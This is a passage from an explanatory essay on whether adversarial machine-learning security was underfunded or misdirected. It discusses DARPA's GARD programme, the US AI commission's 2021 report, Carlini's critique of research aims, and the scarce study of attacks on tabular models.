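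The first reply is stronger than the second. In those years researchers were also extending attacks to other systems, such as speech recognition and federated learning, so parts of the field were at an early stage even as the whole grew older. Zhang accepts a moderate version of the objection, that some areas still need mostly attack research.

Another objection is that more papers would not help. On this view, enough defences exist, but companies don't use them because they slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. But other people can't test or improve private defences, so Zhang still sees a need for public research. Zhang leaves open which rewards would work.

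Both problems seem to exist. Many image defences were too weak to be worth adopting, and companies often relax the hard boundaries that do protect agents.

### Funding

In January 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It wrote that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" because defence might prove much harder than attack (quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, 2019). MeriTalk, which dates the notice to 24 January, describes an arms race in which new attacks appear as soon as defences against earlier ones are ready.

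DARPA's *GARD* describes a "rapidly proliferating field" with dozens of attacks and defences. But DARPA objected that the field had no comprehensive theory of why models are vulnerable, that defences worked only against particular attacks, and that researchers often measured robustness in simple ways with little relevance to security. DARPA's announcement (2019) also criticises defences for protecting only against attacks defined in advance.

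Hava Siegelmann, who managed GARD, said in a statement quoted by Military Embedded Systems that researchers had concentrated over the previous decade on making machine learning practical and more efficient. Her account also gives some support to the view that security came second.

GARD paid for both research and shared tools. Intel described the contract it led with the Georgia Institute of Technology as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. In December 2021 DARPA (2021) announced the public release of tools for testing defences, including Armory, a platform for repeatable tests, and a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. Google Research contributed "test dummies", sample defences based on common ideas that researchers can practise attacking. These tools at least addressed the shortage of people able to test a defence properly.

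The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, was harsher in its final report of March 2021. It wrote that, with rare exceptions, engineers had treated the protection of AI systems as "an afterthought", with "inadequate investment in research and development". *AI SECURITY*, an excerpt from Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book, quotes the passage. The commission recommended that government agencies work out how attackers might target their important AI systems and create teams to test those systems by attacking them.

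In this passage, the commission judges whether investment in AI security was adequate but gives no percentage, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of the share of AI money that went to security. Siva Kumar, who led the Microsoft interviews in 2020, and Anderson share the commission's view and write that very few government bodies or companies had invested in securing AI. Both worked in AI security, so they knew the subject well but had an interest in more spending on it.

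Siva Kumar and Anderson try to quantify the lag with help from David Evans, a computer security professor at the University of Virginia. Evans told them that a protection in an operating system counts as acceptable if an attack has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. Attacks on the most robust learning systems succeeded about half the time, so they ask whether people tolerate 200 million times as much risk from AI. The comparison is loose, because it sets a design standard for one protective mechanism against test results for a whole model, often with an attacker who knows the model's weights. Operating systems also have flaws that let attackers get around such mechanisms. The comparison still shows how far robust accuracy was from what security engineers normally expect.

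Funding continued after the commission's report. In November 2022 the US Department of Defense asked companies for tools to test AI, including some to measure robustness against attacks. The US Air Force Research Laboratory helped to fund *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024), which covers attacks on network intrusion detectors. These examples show that funders had noticed the subject, but not how security's share of AI funding changed.

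### Too little research, or too much of the wrong kind

The field produced 33,000 articles in six years, and some researchers think its real problem was direction rather than neglect. In slides for a talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) asked why people study the subject and listed three possible aims: models that are more robust in general, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. Progress towards one does not necessarily help with the others. For example, as an earlier section described, a network can resist every small change anyone has tried and still fail when someone draws a line across the image.

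Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, a literature review published by the UK government, similarly found that academic researchers usually tested their methods in laboratories with unrealistic threat models. Most research and guidance was about designing secure systems, and much less was about developing, running and monitoring them.

Research was also spread unevenly across types of model. Many models that banks use to detect fraud or assess loans learn from tables, with a row for each customer or payment. People have an obvious financial motive to deceive these models, while few would gain from making a network mistake a cat for a dog. Yet *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found only 53 papers on attacks against models that learn from tables, in 46 venues. Carlini's list was more than 250 times as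 long, though the review probably used stricter criteria.

A low count like this is better evidence of neglect than the word "underexplored" in a paper's abstract. Saini and colleagues call attacks and defences in network traffic "relatively underexplored", but later in the same paper they refer to "extensive research" on the subject and say it lacks a comprehensive overview of three kinds of attack. Researchers have a reason to describe a gap that their own paper fills, so the word can appear even in a well-studied field.

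The uneven distribution may persist because researchers move to new topics. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists the security and safety of language models among the 50 fastest-growing topics in all the science ETO tracks. Although banks still use tabular data, work on attacks against tabular models levelled off after 2021, and *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* suggests that interest in generative AI may be one reason.
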